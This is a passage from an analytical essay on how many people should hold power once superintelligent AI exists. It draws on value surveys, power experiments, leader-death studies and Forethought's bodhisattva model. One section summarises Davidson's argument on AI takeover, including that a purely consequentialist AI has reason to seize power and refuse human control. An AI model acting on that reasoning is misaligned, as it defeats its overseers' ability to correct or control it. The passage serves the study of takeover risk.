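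Measurement error makes compatriots look more different than they are. The same person may give different answers on different days, and this noise counts as variation within countries. Falk and colleagues note that repeated answers to single survey questions typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. Correcting for that would raise the between-country share of variation in altruism to between 20 and 25 percent, and a very pessimistic correction would raise it to 37 percent, roughly triple the uncorrected share. Even then, the typical gap between compatriots would be 79 percent of the gap between two random people.

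Age, gender and self-rated skill at maths explain little of the remaining variation in altruism. Women score 0.10 standard deviations higher than men, and age makes no clear difference. Together with country, these characteristics explain only 13 percent of the variance, barely more than country does alone. Choosing power holders by nationality or demographic group would therefore be little better than chance at finding generous ones.

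### What people say matters to them

Willingness to donate is only a small part of a value system. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed questionnaires that cover more by asking people how important they find aims such as security, tradition, independence and the welfare of others. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, combined data from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries.

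Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People almost everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity values seemed likely to be shared within a culture but not outside it. They also checked whether the agreement was an artefact, for instance because people judge themselves against their neighbours or because some cultures use rating scales differently, and ruled out both explanations.

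People can agree that an abstract value is important but disagree about what it means. Two people may both rate freedom highly, for example, while one means freedom from government and the other means freedom from poverty. More specific questions reveal larger differences between countries on some subjects. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, analysed answers to 243 questions from 87,882 people in 59 countries in the latest wave of the World Values Survey. Differences between countries accounted for, on average, 31 percent of the variance on questions about sexuality and 26 percent on religion, but only 9 percent on science and technology. The importance of family hardly varied between countries.

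| Trait or subject | Variance between countries | Gap between compatriots, relative to two random people |
|---|---|---|
| Negative reciprocity | 7% | 96% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 95% |
| Altruism | 12% | 94% |
| Patience | 14% | 93% |
| Religion | 26% | 86% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 83% |

The last column applies the same square-root formula to each row, without correcting for measurement error. No question in the study had more than half its variance between countries, and grouping people by town, region or cultural zone gave much the same pattern. The choice of countries affected the results more. When Palikot and colleagues added a large European survey, the correlation between the new and old results was only 0.60.

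Religion may matter more to the long-run future than attitudes to technology, because it often includes a view about the purpose of life. If so, the lower rows of the table are more relevant, and the altruism figure overstates how independent compatriots' values are. But even for religion, most of the variation is within countries.

### The very generous and the very harmful

Averages and variances, like the effective number, are poor measures of how common exceptional people are. Suppose that altruism follows a bell curve with the same spread in two countries whose averages are half a standard deviation apart. The more altruistic country would then have between four and five times as many people who are more than three standard deviations above the other country's average. Two populations can therefore mostly overlap and still differ a lot in how many exceptional people they contain. We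 don't know whether altruism follows a bell curve that far from the average. We can't find out from the donation question, because someone who would donate the whole 1,000 euros gets the top score whether or not they would also give away their life savings.

Laboratory experiments show more directly what people do when nothing compels them to be generous. In a *dictator game*, one player receives some money and decides how much to pass to another player, who has no say. On average, dictators give away between a fifth and a third of the money. Roughly a fifth of them split it equally and about a third keep everything. Giving falls by around half if even the experimenter can't tell who gave what.

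In *Dictator games* (2011), Engel pooled the results of such experiments, mostly with students, from 35 countries. He found that giving rose with age and didn't differ between men and women. Falk and colleagues found the reverse on both points. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and confirmed most of his results. But they found that letting dictators take money from the other player as well as give it substantially reduced giving, whereas Engel had found no significant effect.

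Some of the generosity in these games therefore depends on who is watching and which choices seem acceptable. A person who controlled part of space might have no audience and many more options, so average giving in the games may overstate how generous they would be. The games also provide little evidence about strong impartial altruism, the willingness to devote most of what one has to strangers on equal terms. Giving 3 dollars out of 10 to a fellow student requires far less. People around the world also vary widely in how they weigh strangers' interests against those of their own group.

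Psychologists often estimate that around 1 percent of adults are psychopaths, people with very little empathy or remorse, though the figure depends on the test and the cut-off. Sadists, who take pleasure in others' suffering, are harder to count because researchers usually score sadism on a continuous scale with no agreed cut-off. People with these traits may be drawn to power, which would make them more common among rulers than in the general population.

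The earlier examples also assumed that 1 percent of people would do harm, but the psychopathy estimate doesn't support this. A psychopath might want only comfort and status, and be indifferent to other people without wanting them to suffer. Someone with ordinary empathy who believes that wrongdoers deserve endless torment could do far more harm with the same resources.

The Global Preference Survey suggests that altruism and willingness to punish, which it calls negative reciprocity, are not simply opposites. Across countries, average levels of the two have a correlation of −0.13, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Individuals who rate themselves as better at maths tend to score slightly higher on both. Countries with higher negative reciprocity have armed conflicts more often. But the measure combines revenge with a readiness to punish people who treat others unfairly,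 which may help keep a society fair. The survey also reports scores relative to the world average, so it can't show what fraction of people would approve of extreme punishments.

### From 1,000 euros to a galaxy

How much people give now is a poor guide to what they would do with vast resources, because people with very different values can give the same small amount. For example, Anna, Ben and Clara might each donate 200 euros out of 1,000. Anna gets diminishing value from money she keeps but linear value from money she gives away. Ben gets diminishing value from both. Clara gets linear value from what she keeps and diminishing value from what she gives. In the table, c is the amount kept, g is the amount given, and ln is the natural logarithm, a standard way to represent diminishing value.

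| Person | What the person maximises | Gift out of 1,000 euros | Gift out of 1 billion euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 800 ln(c) + g | 200 | 999,999,200 |
| Ben | 0.8 ln(c) + 0.2 ln(g) | 200 | 200,000,000 |
| Clara | c + 200 ln(g) | 200 | 200 |

All three would get the same score on the survey's donation question. But if each controlled a galaxy, Anna would devote almost all of it to others, Ben a fifth, and Clara almost nothing. The functions are invented, and few people are likely to be as extreme as Anna or Clara. Still, the example shows that an answer about 1,000 euros reveals little about how someone would use vastly more resources unless we know roughly how quickly each kind of value diminishes.

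Surveys also record people's views on familiar subjects, before any long reflection. Forethought points out that many people have no view on the questions that could determine how good the future is, such as how to treat digital minds or whether creating new happy lives is good.

### Shared ends or shared means

Besides citing survey averages, people who are optimistic about human agreement can point out that almost everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, and that many apparently moral disputes are really about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. If better information settled such disputes, people might find that they already share most of their fundamental values.

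Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal, so people who agree on their value may be agreeing only about means. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. But with advanced technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have few meaningful preferences left, and the second might regard that as a disaster. If each listed improvements in order of priority, the two lists might match for a long way before one person's next step ruled out the other's best future.

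Social pressure can also make people seem more alike than they are. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. If such pressure disappeared, hidden differences might emerge, although the Mormon case also shows that outward conformity can turn into real belief.

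To separate personal conviction from conformity, *What Kinds of Value Motives* surveyed 1,456 people in eight countries about what they valued and what their society expected them to value. How highly people themselves rated openness to change, as against conservation, predicted their moral attitudes, and their ratings of what society expected did too, to some extent. This suggests that conformity partly explains people's moral attitudes, though a questionnaire can't show what people would think without social pressure.

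Values seem to have converged over time, which is another reason for optimism, though a disputed one. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that industrialisation has tended to bring more secular values and more emphasis on self-expression, and that most dictatorships now claim to be democracies, but they doubt that this reflects a steady movement towards the truth. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries won wars or because those values suited industrial economies, and neither cause will necessarily continue once human labour has lost its economic value. It is also unclear whether values are converging at all. Palikot and colleagues cite recent evidence that values emphasising tolerance and self-expression have diverged globally, especially between rich Western countries and the rest, while neighbouring countries have become more alike.

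The objection that people share only means is convincing for wealth and for much of the value people place on health. It is weaker for family and close relationships, which people worldwide rate highly and seem to want for their own sake. So humans probably share some final values. But a loving family needs only a tiny part of one planet's resources, so two people could agree completely about its importance and still want entirely different uses for the remaining resources of 20 billion galaxies.

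## What a single ruler would be like

We have so far assumed that the single ruler is a random person. Someone who seized control of the world would not be, and holding all the power might then change him. On a linear view, a single ruler does better than an equal split only if he is more likely than the average person to use resources well, so the comparison depends on what kind of person seizes power and how holding it affects him.

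### Who would seize power

Suppose 1 percent of people are malevolent, and each of them is k times as likely as anyone else to become sole ruler. The chance of a malevolent ruler is then

0.01k / (0.01k + 0.99).

If 1 percent of people would make bad rulers, and they are 10 times as likely as others to seize power, the chance that a single ruler is one of them is 9 percent. That chance rises to 34 percent if they are 50 times as likely, and to 50 percent if they are 100 times as likely. Selection can also work against good rulers. If 10 percent of people hold the right values, but their scruples make them half as likely as others to seize power, the chance of a ruler with the right values falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

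Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, give reasons to think that k is large. They point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits helped cause some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Psychologists group these traits with Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, as the "dark tetrad" (without sadism, the "dark triad"). Althaus and Baumann treat the traits as matters of degree. Many people flatter their bosses or enjoy a political opponent's minor embarrassment, but very few enjoy watching torture or would kill former friends to secure their position. Althaus and Baumann call only those few "malevolent".

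Infamous dictators show that malevolent people can become rulers. But they are weak evidence about k, because they are singled out for the catastrophes they caused and so aren't a representative sample of rulers. Estimating k would require knowing how common malevolent traits are among all rulers, including obscure ones.

The malevolent people who gain the most power may also be hard to spot. *Reimagining malevolence*, a primer on the subject, notes that very violent people often end up in prison or dead, which limits the harm they do. Many tests treat impulsiveness as a key feature of psychopathy, yet psychopaths with good self-control may do more damage over the long run. A takeover that needed years of planning would favour these people. According to *What is malevolence?*, dark traits are compatible with moral convictions, so someone with sincere ideals may still be malevolent.

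### Comparing a human takeover with an AI takeover

Many people who worry about AI fear that AI systems will take over the world themselves. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a person who used AI to take over would be worse than the AI systems.

Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does to some extent. Developers can watch an AI system constantly during training and reward it for being kind and honest. Davidson thought the systems of early 2025 were already nicer and more patient than most people, and he expected future systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

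But the average matters less than the kind of person or AI that would take over. Davidson first pictures two bell curves of how good an agent's values are, one for people and one for AI systems. The AI curve has a higher average but is much wider, because we know far less about what values future systems will have. If only agents with values below some low threshold seize power, the AI systems that do so could have worse values than the people who do, despite the higher AI average.

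But he argues that anyone who cares only about consequences has a reason to seize power, however good their goals are. People hold back mostly out of respect for law, property and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

The same reasoning applies to people. Leading a coup shows that a person lacks certain scruples, and in humans this often goes with callousness and self-obsession. Davidson expects a person who takes over to have strong dark-triad traits. People can also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. This could matter a great deal when comparing human and AI rulers, because an AI that filled space with something worthless would produce a future that scores about 0, while a vengeful human could produce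 one that scores below 0.

Davidson also expects that any AI able to take over would be competent enough to avoid disastrous mistakes in handling threats and dangerous technologies, although a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

The weakest part of the argument is its confidence in training. Davidson himself warns that developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks such as programming, rewarding it for getting things done. Systems trained this way might want to make efficient progress on problems and care little about anyone's welfare. Reinforcement learning has also often produced systems with goals that their designers didn't intend. The case that a human ruler could be very bad would still hold even if an AI takeover turned out to be worse.

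### Whether AI changes the selection

Past dictators rose by out-manoeuvring rivals and intimidating opponents. Taking over with AI might depend less on those skills and more on technical foresight and recognising early how much is at stake. If so, the winner might be an engineer or executive whose values are no worse than average. He would probably fall short of an ideal ruler, but so would most people, and it is fairer to compare him with them.

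However, technical foresight doesn't make anyone kind. People also often gain power because others trust them and choose to work with them, but a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems no longer needs anyone's trust. AI could therefore weaken selection for trustworthiness as well as for ruthlessness, and it's unclear which effect would be larger.

An illegitimate takeover would still require a willingness to override everyone else. Some good people might do it if a reliable AI told them that the alternative was extinction or a worse tyrant. Ambitious people would readily accept the same argument because it would justify what they already wanted to do. So k is probably above 1 even for a takeover by technical means, but nobody has good evidence about how far above.

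### Whether secure power improves people

Davidson raises the hopeful possibility that a ruler with dark traits who already has everything would have less reason to mistreat others, since people with these traits often do so to get something. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, took this idea much further in a 2026 debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. They still disagreed after exchanging and revising their statements about ten times over a month.

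Herd argues that secure power would make most people better. Past rulers risked being tortured to death along with their families if they lost power, and cruelty to rivals often kept them safe. A ruler with a loyal superintelligent AI and no competitors would have nothing to fear. Herd thinks that circumstances largely shape how people behave, and that character changes over time more than most of us expect. Centuries of safety might therefore turn a mildly kind person into a very kind one. Generosity would also cost such a ruler almost nothing, even if he made everyone richer than a king.

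Herd attributes most of the suffering under past dictatorships to greed, ignorance and incompetence. One of his examples is a Soviet regional party chief who assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. An honest AI adviser would have exposed the plan at once.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent if one powerful person controls superintelligent AI for as long as they like. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 percent for the people most likely to gain such control. These are personal guesses, and he says he is very uncertain about them. If 1 percent of people are malevolent, the 10 percent figure corresponds to a k of about 11. Herd also thinks one ruler would be less dangerous than giving everyone powerful AI, though he would prefer that nobody build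 superintelligence yet.

Cousin_it replies that people have usually fared worse when rulers had more power over them. King Leopold II treated Belgians well while treating the Congolese horribly, so his character alone can't explain the difference. Herd answers that Leopold wanted money from rubber, which a ruler with AI wouldn't need to extract from anyone. Cousin_it objects that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and that didn't protect them. Herd answers that settlers wanted their land. Cousin_it then imagines a ruler rich enough to spare land and resources for his favourite creatures. Such a ruler might design new creatures he liked better and discard existing people. He might also mean well and force everyone to live by his religion or ideology.

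Herd's answers work better against harm done for profit than against indifference and sincere fanaticism, which don't depend on scarcity. Another participant pointed out that many people who are physically safe today still worry about what others think of them. Herd accepted this, but suggested that a ruler could most easily win approval by giving people good lives. The ruler could also have his AI make everyone admire him.

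### Whether a ruler would ask to become better

One objection in the discussion after the debate was that a ruler might never ask for moral improvement. People often grow because something has gone wrong in their lives, whereas a ruler could have endless entertainment. A three-year-old who got everything he asked for, and matured only when he asked to, probably wouldn't become an admirable adult.

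Herd finds it unlikely that anyone would choose an unimaginative future and never change his mind. But time alone might not help, because the ruler could make some other irreversible choice first. Suppose that each year he has a chance *a* of asking for honest moral guidance that permanently improves him, and a chance *b* of altering his own mind or his AI in a way that rules this out. If both chances are small, the probability that he improves first is about *a* / (*a* + *b*). With *a* at 1 percent and *b* at 3 percent, it is about 25 percent. Ruling for a million years would make one or the other nearly certain, but wouldn't make improvement more likely to come first.

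Herd replied that the ruler need not change. If he feels even slightly more goodwill than ill will towards others, he can tell his AI to make their lives better, in as much or as little detail as he likes. This is more plausible than the claim that power improves people, but it supports a more modest conclusion, because Herd calls an outcome good if, roughly, the people living in it and many thoughtful people today would approve of it. A ruler could achieve that with a tiny part of the available resources and use the rest for himself.

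On a linear view, such a future might score very low. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the ruler puts 1 percent of resources to the best use and the other 99 percent to neutral uses, for a score of 0.01. If the future in the other 5 percent of cases scores below −0.19, the expected value of his rule is negative. Someone could therefore accept Herd's probabilities and still think a single ruler would be worse than extinction. On a view where a common-sense utopia is enough for a high score, the same probabilities would make his rule look very promising.

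### Experiments on power

Some experiments support Herd's claim about insecurity. In *The essential tension between leadership and power* (2010), Maner and Mead put people in charge of small groups. When leaders could lose their position, those with a strong desire for dominance withheld useful information from the group and excluded or sidelined its most skilled member, while other leaders didn't. The selfish behaviour disappeared when the group was competing against another group, a pressure that a ruler of the whole world would never face.

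Other results count against the idea that more power brings out the best in people. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder, Pralong and Antonakis gave leaders complete control over payments to themselves and their followers. Leaders could earn more by choosing options that reduced the group's total. In an experiment with 478 participants, they did so more when they had more followers or a wider choice of options. A second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Leaders who were more honest behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the corrupting effect of power.

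A sole ruler would be safe from rivals and free from scrutiny, and these seem to have opposite effects on behavior. Safety from rivals may remove a reason for cruelty, but freedom from scrutiny probably makes people more selfish, as the anonymous dictator games suggest. Herd's argument relies on the first effect and mostly neglects the second. However, the dictator games were brief and played for small sums, so we can't infer from them how centuries of absolute power would affect someone.

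### What leaders' deaths reveal

Real countries provide evidence on a larger scale, although mostly about economic growth. It is hard to tell whether leaders cause growth, because voters and plotters often remove them when the economy is doing badly. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. Its data cover 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and include 57 such deaths with enough growth data to use.

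For each death, they compared average annual growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. Chance alone makes these two averages differ. If growth varies from year to year with variance σ², and leaders have no effect, the difference has a variance of 2σ²/5. If leaders do matter, the variance is

2σ²/5 + 2θ²(1 − ρ),

where θ is the change in growth from a leader one standard deviation better, and ρ is the correlation in quality between successive leaders. Jones and Olken found a variance 31 percent higher than chance would produce. With σ at 6 percentage points and ρ at 0, this implies that θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

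The effect came from autocracies, where θ was about 2.1 points. An autocrat one standard deviation better than another would therefore leave his country about 23 percent richer after ten years. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. Among autocracies, the effect appeared only in those without political parties, where it was strong. Growth in China averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died.

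This is good evidence that one person's character and decisions matter more when nobody can restrain him. But it concerns the spread of outcomes. Growth hardly changed on average after a leader died, and on a linear view a wider spread doesn't by itself lower expected value.

Jones and Olken also ran something close to a test of whether power corrupts. If rulers get worse the longer they rule, growth should tend to pick up more after a long-serving one dies, and if they get better, it should tend to fall. They found that time in office predicted neither change, which gives no support to the pessimists or to Herd. But with only 57 deaths and such volatile growth, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Also, none of these leaders had the kind of security that Herd describes.

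Even if leaders matter, identifying the good ones is a separate problem. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) adapted a method for estimating how much individual teachers raise test scores. They applied it to economic growth data from 1951 to 2014 to try to separate each leader's contribution from luck, regional trends and the country's usual growth rate.

Luck affected growth much more than leaders did. In simulations based on realistic figures, leaders' true contributions to growth had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, while random noise in a single year's growth had a standard deviation of 5 points. Judging leaders by average growth during their time in office gave a typical error of 3.22 points. Assuming that all leaders were equally good gave an error of only 1.5 points, and the best method reduced it to 1.28. Of about 650 real leaders who had served at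 least three years, Easterly and Pennings could confidently distinguish the contributions of only about 45 from zero.

Autocrats were no more common among those 45 than one would expect. Easterly and Pennings also found that the quality of leaders varies more in autocracies, which is consistent with Jones and Olken, but growth there is so erratic that the differences are hard to attribute to particular people. If decades of economic statistics rarely show who was good for growth, people hoping to install a benevolent ruler are unlikely to learn from a candidate's record how he would use a galaxy.

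Growth is also a poor measure of a ruler's values. A cruel ruler may want a strong economy to pay for his army, and a kind one may ruin his country by following a bad economic theory. Easterly and Pennings note that many of history's "great men" are almost as famous for tyranny as for economic success. With superintelligent advice, rulers would presumably differ much less in economic competence, so the main differences between them would be in their values.

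### The loss of critics

A ruler who starts with mistaken values could still improve if people argued with him, and Herd expects that they would. The ruler Herd describes is safe from violence but still hears people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and he will almost certainly ask his AI whether they have a point. He could order the AI to flatter him, but he would remember giving the order, so fooling himself this way would be harder than ordinary self-deception.

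Cousin_it thinks rulers have always wanted yes-men and would insist on a yes-man AI from the start. The ruler's picture of the world would then drift, and he would probably come to see himself as more important and other people as less real. Herd partly agrees, conceding that leaders attract flatterers, and that people avoid those who raise painful questions and might tell an AI to avoid such questions too.

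A single ruler's subjects are poor substitutes for critics who hold power themselves. As Forethought points out, even subjects who dare to speak may lack the AI labour to develop an unwelcome view properly. The ruler may also not take them seriously. Other power holders don't have these problems, which helps explain why Forethought guesses that most of the benefit from criticism comes from moving from one power holder to between 10 and 100 ideologically diverse ones.

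Arithmetic shows why the benefit might level off so early. Suppose each power holder has an independent 10 percent chance of being willing and able to talk another out of a particular mistake. A sole ruler has no such critic. A member of a group of ten has a 61 percent chance of having at least one, and in a group of thirty the chance is 95 percent. If each person's chance is only 2 percent, the chance of having at least one critic is 17 percent in a group of ten and about 86 percent in a group of a hundred. Making the group much larger than that adds little, unless the necessary insight is very rare.

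These figures assume that members' blind spots are independent, which is unlikely in a like-minded group. Forethought suggests that a joint coup by an AI lab and government officials might be better in this respect than a coup by either alone, because the two groups would be more likely to disagree. They would still need different sources of advice. In the Apex AI story, a mistake in one company's systems could mislead the whole council.

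## The chance that someone with rare good values holds a share

A group of thirty people may include enough critics to catch an ordinary mistake. But if only one person in 10,000 holds the right values, the group almost certainly won't include anyone who holds them, so nobody in it is likely to pursue them. In its April 2026 essay *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought asks how large a group must be before it probably includes such a person, and how much good that person could do. The essay credits its central model to MacAskill.

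### Bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers

The model has three types of power holder. A *bodhisattva* (in Buddhism, someone who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings) wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with varied societies of flourishing beings. The model treats these as the correct values. A *rival* wants the same resources for something incompatible, such as untouched space, copies of himself, or a different kind of flourishing. An *easygoer* values extra resources less the more he has. He might want a happy human civilisation across the Milky Way and hardly care what happens beyond it. Forethought assumes most people are easygoers.

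Suppose the power holders auction off space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, but more distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals buy them all. If each of these buyers has the same budget, B bodhisattvas and R rivals produce a future worth

B / (B + R).

Three bodhisattvas and one rival would therefore produce a future worth 0.75, even if the group also contained a million easygoers. If the group contained only easygoers, the distant galaxies, which hold nearly all resources, would go unused, and the future would be worth about 0.

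### The expected value for a group of any size

Forethought plots the expected value as a curve and gives its upper limit, but a short derivation gives the value for any number of holders. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen holder is a bodhisattva, and q the chance that he is a rival. A group of N holders contains neither type with probability (1 − p − q)^N, and is then worth 0. Otherwise, at least one person wants the distant galaxies. Each person who wants them is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so bodhisattvas on average make up that fraction of the buyers, however many buyers there are. This gives

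expected value = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a single random ruler has an expected value of 0.0001. A group of 1,000 has an expected value of about 0.09, a group of 10,000 about 0.43, and a group of 100,000 about 0.50.

After that, the curve is flat. A group of 100,000 contains about ten bodhisattvas and ten rivals, and a group of a million contains about a hundred of each, so bodhisattvas still buy half the distant galaxies on average. The larger group only makes the result more predictable, with the standard deviation of the future's value falling from about 0.11 to 0.04. At 10,000 holders, the outcome still depends heavily on luck. There is a 23 percent chance that bodhisattvas buy all the distant galaxies, a 23 percent chance that rivals do, a 40 percent chance that the two types share them, and a 14 percent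 chance that nobody wants them.

Dividing power helps here, even though value is linear, because easygoers give up what they don't want. If there were no easygoers, p + q would equal 1 and the expected value would be p for a group of any size, as it was when power holders used their own shares. With easygoers, dividing power can multiply the expected value by up to 1/(p + q), which is 5,000 in this example.

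A single ruler would be better than a large group only if the ruler had a more than even chance of being a bodhisattva. Even if the struggle for power made bodhisattvas a hundred times as likely to win as they would be under random selection, that chance would be only about 1 percent. The argument also applies to people who reject the bodhisattvas' values. A rival who judged the future by his own standard could swap p and q in the formula and would also prefer a large random group to a random ruler.

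### How common bodhisattvas are

Forethought estimates the rate of bodhisattvas by multiplying three factors. Between 0.1 and 50 percent of people might be committed enough to use most of their resources to do the most good, as they see it. Of those, between 10 and 50 percent might reflect on their values in the right way. Of the people who meet both conditions, between 1 and 100 percent might start from the right moral intuitions. The resulting rate is between 1 in a million and 1 in 4.

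In a population of eight billion, that is anywhere from 8,000 to two billion bodhisattvas. No survey comes close to measuring these factors. Willingness to give away part of 1,000 euros is weak evidence about the first factor, and the other two depend on which moral view is correct. The top of the range also fits badly with the rest of the model, which assumes bodhisattvas are rare.

Forethought suggests that rivals may be about as common as bodhisattvas, because both types must care about distant galaxies and keep finding uses for more resources. The table assumes the two rates are equal. The middle column sets both at 1 in 10,000, and the last column averages over rates from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million, treating every order of magnitude as equally likely.

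| Random power holders | Both rates 1 in 10,000 | Rates unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the rates are unknown, each tenfold increase in the group adds about 0.09 until the group reaches 100,000 or so. Forethought calls this logarithmic returns. The pattern comes from uncertainty about the rates. If we knew them, the curve would rise almost in proportion to the group's size and then level off quite abruptly.

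### Ten thousand to a million

Taking all its models together, Forethought estimates that the best number of power holders is about 10,000 to 1,000,000. The bodhisattva model levels off at roughly the upper figure. The lower figure comes partly from adding destroyers, rare people who would ruin everything if they could, because each extra holder might be one.

In the bodhisattva model, eight billion holders do just as well as a million, so the model gives no reason to exclude anyone. It does suggest that some forms of concentration are much worse than others. With unknown rates, going from everyone to a million random holders barely lowers the expected value, while going from a million to ten lowers it from 0.50 to 0.09. Forethought concludes that preventing AI-enabled coups by small groups is especially important, more so than preventing more diffuse concentration such as rising wealth inequality.

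Forethought expects the optimal number of power holders to be higher than the models suggest, because the models leave out unfairness, illegitimacy, the selection of bad rulers and the possibility that the correct values have diminishing returns. The selection of bad rulers is a reason to oppose coups, but it wouldn't be a reason to oppose choosing 10,000 people by lottery. Diminishing returns can raise or lower the optimum.

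### When power holders resemble one another

The formula treats each holder as an independent draw from humanity. Suppose instead that 10,000 holders belong to 100 factions of 100 people, and everyone in a faction has the same values. The group still contains one bodhisattva on average, but it has a 99 percent chance of containing none and about a 1 percent chance of containing a whole faction of them. In the model, this group is equivalent to 100 independent holders, so its expected value is 0.01 instead of 0.43.

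A close-knit group could also have an unusual rate of bodhisattvas. If 1% of an AI lab's employees were bodhisattvas and 1% were rivals, giving power to ten randomly chosen employees would have an expected value of 0.09, the same as giving it to 1,000 random people. Nobody knows whether such a lab exists, and people who seize power are not a random sample of their colleagues.

The most worrying scenarios involve very few people. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), Stefan Torges estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. He bases this on his judgement and a simple model that also relies on his guesses. A future controlled by 25 random people would have an expected value of 0.0025 if both rates were 1 in 10,000, or about 0.13 if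 the rates were unknown. But most of Torges's scenarios involve a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company.

Reflection could make similar people's values diverge, especially if, as Forethought suggests, they choose AI advisers with different training and personalities or turn themselves into very different kinds of beings. This would make the assumption of independent draws more realistic, but reflection could also turn easygoers into rivals.

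### When more than a tenth are rivals

Easygoers are the majority in the model because most people today seem to care little about distant galaxies. Forethought suggests this might change if people develop more ambitious goals after reflection, look for new goals once their ordinary wants are satisfied, or gain technology that lets them benefit personally from enormous amounts of resources.

A few bodhisattvas can't achieve much if more than 10 percent of holders are rivals. In the table, 1 in 10,000 holders is a bodhisattva, and the share of rivals varies.

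| Random power holders | Rivals 1 in 10,000 | Rivals 1 in 1,000 | Rivals 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

In the last column, even sharing power among all of humanity loses 99.9 percent of the achievable value. The curve levels off at around 1/q holders, so including more than a few dozen people adds little. A large group might still do well by pooling money for goods that everyone values a little, which is the subject of Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026).

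A large number of rivals does less damage if bodhisattvas become common too. Suppose reflection turns 10 percent of people into bodhisattvas and another 10 percent into rivals. A random ruler then gives an expected value of 0.10, and ten random holders give 0.45. So the ratio of bodhisattvas to rivals limits how high the expected value can rise as holders are added, and their combined rate determines how many holders are needed to get close to that limit.

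Holders with weak opposing preferences could do as much damage as committed rivals. Suppose 10,000 holders include one bodhisattva, who spends her whole budget on distant galaxies, and 9,999 people who each spend a thousandth of their budget on keeping those galaxies empty. Together they outspend her about ten to one, so she gets only an eleventh of the galaxies. This is a serious problem for the model, because it is much easier to imagine ordinary people having mild preferences about space than a strong desire for it.

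The model also assumes that what rivals create is worth almost nothing. Forethought assumes, for instance, that the most flourishing minds possible are far more valuable than human-like ones. If every rival wanted societies of human-like minds, and these were half as valuable as what bodhisattvas would build, a large group split equally between bodhisattvas and rivals would achieve 0.75 instead of 0.50.

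### Whether distant space would be for sale

Without trade, the gain from a larger group disappears. If a treaty gave every holder an equal part of space and banned transfers, bodhisattvas would control one ten-thousandth of it on average, and the expected value would be 0.0001 for a group of any size.

An auction also needs a seller whose ownership everyone respects. In a Forethought podcast from November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also discuss whether the country could then keep its rivals out of space. Parrack expects the United States to become able to dominate space but to refrain from doing so. If it did claim all of space, N would be the number of Americans with a say in how to use it, however many people held power on Earth.

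If space went to whoever arrived first, speed would matter more than willingness to pay. In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses ways good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against others, including "locust-like" ones. Forethought uses "locusts" to mean people who value expanding through space as fast as possible. A bodhisattva who stopped to build good societies along the way could easily lose to them.

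### Unequal shares and diminishing value

The formula gives bodhisattvas and rivals equal resources on average. If each rival had ten times as much to spend as each bodhisattva, a large group with equal numbers of both would score 0.09 instead of 0.50, or 0.91 if the advantage were reversed. Rivals might be richer because ruthless people are better at accumulating wealth. But bodhisattvas, by definition, devote most of their resources to their goal, whereas someone who wants copies of himself may also want a lot of luxury.

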